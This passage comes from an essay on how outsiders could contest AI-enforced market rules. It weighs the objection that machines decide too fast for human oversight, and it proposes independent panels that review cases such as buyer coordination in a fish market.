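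An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a deeper reason for outside control. It argues that nobody can specify democratic norms completely in advance, because people keep revising them through their daily dealings with one another. On this view, an order is democratic because the people can reshape or replace the institutions that classify conduct as acceptable or not. The essay also explains why such changes needn't cause chaos. When a legislature makes seat belts compulsory, for example, people adjust because they trust the procedure behind the change. A published specification with an accepted way to contest it could work similarly.

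The main obstacle is speed, because machines decide far faster than people can oversee them, as Almeida and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of local experiments under human supervision is an Australian platform that helps public servants use AI tools, which doesn't show that outsiders can overturn a rule that harms them. Outsiders also have to understand the rule, and few people can read Event Calculus clauses.

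The objection about speed is much stronger against human approval of each action than against a power to contest rules, since a rule may stay in force for months and affect thousands of sales. A fishermen's association could bring a case in which three buyers took turns, ask an independent panel to decide whether they were coordinating, and leave the operator to write a new version of the rule. The case would then be added to the market's tests, so that somebody would notice if a later version permitted the same conduct.
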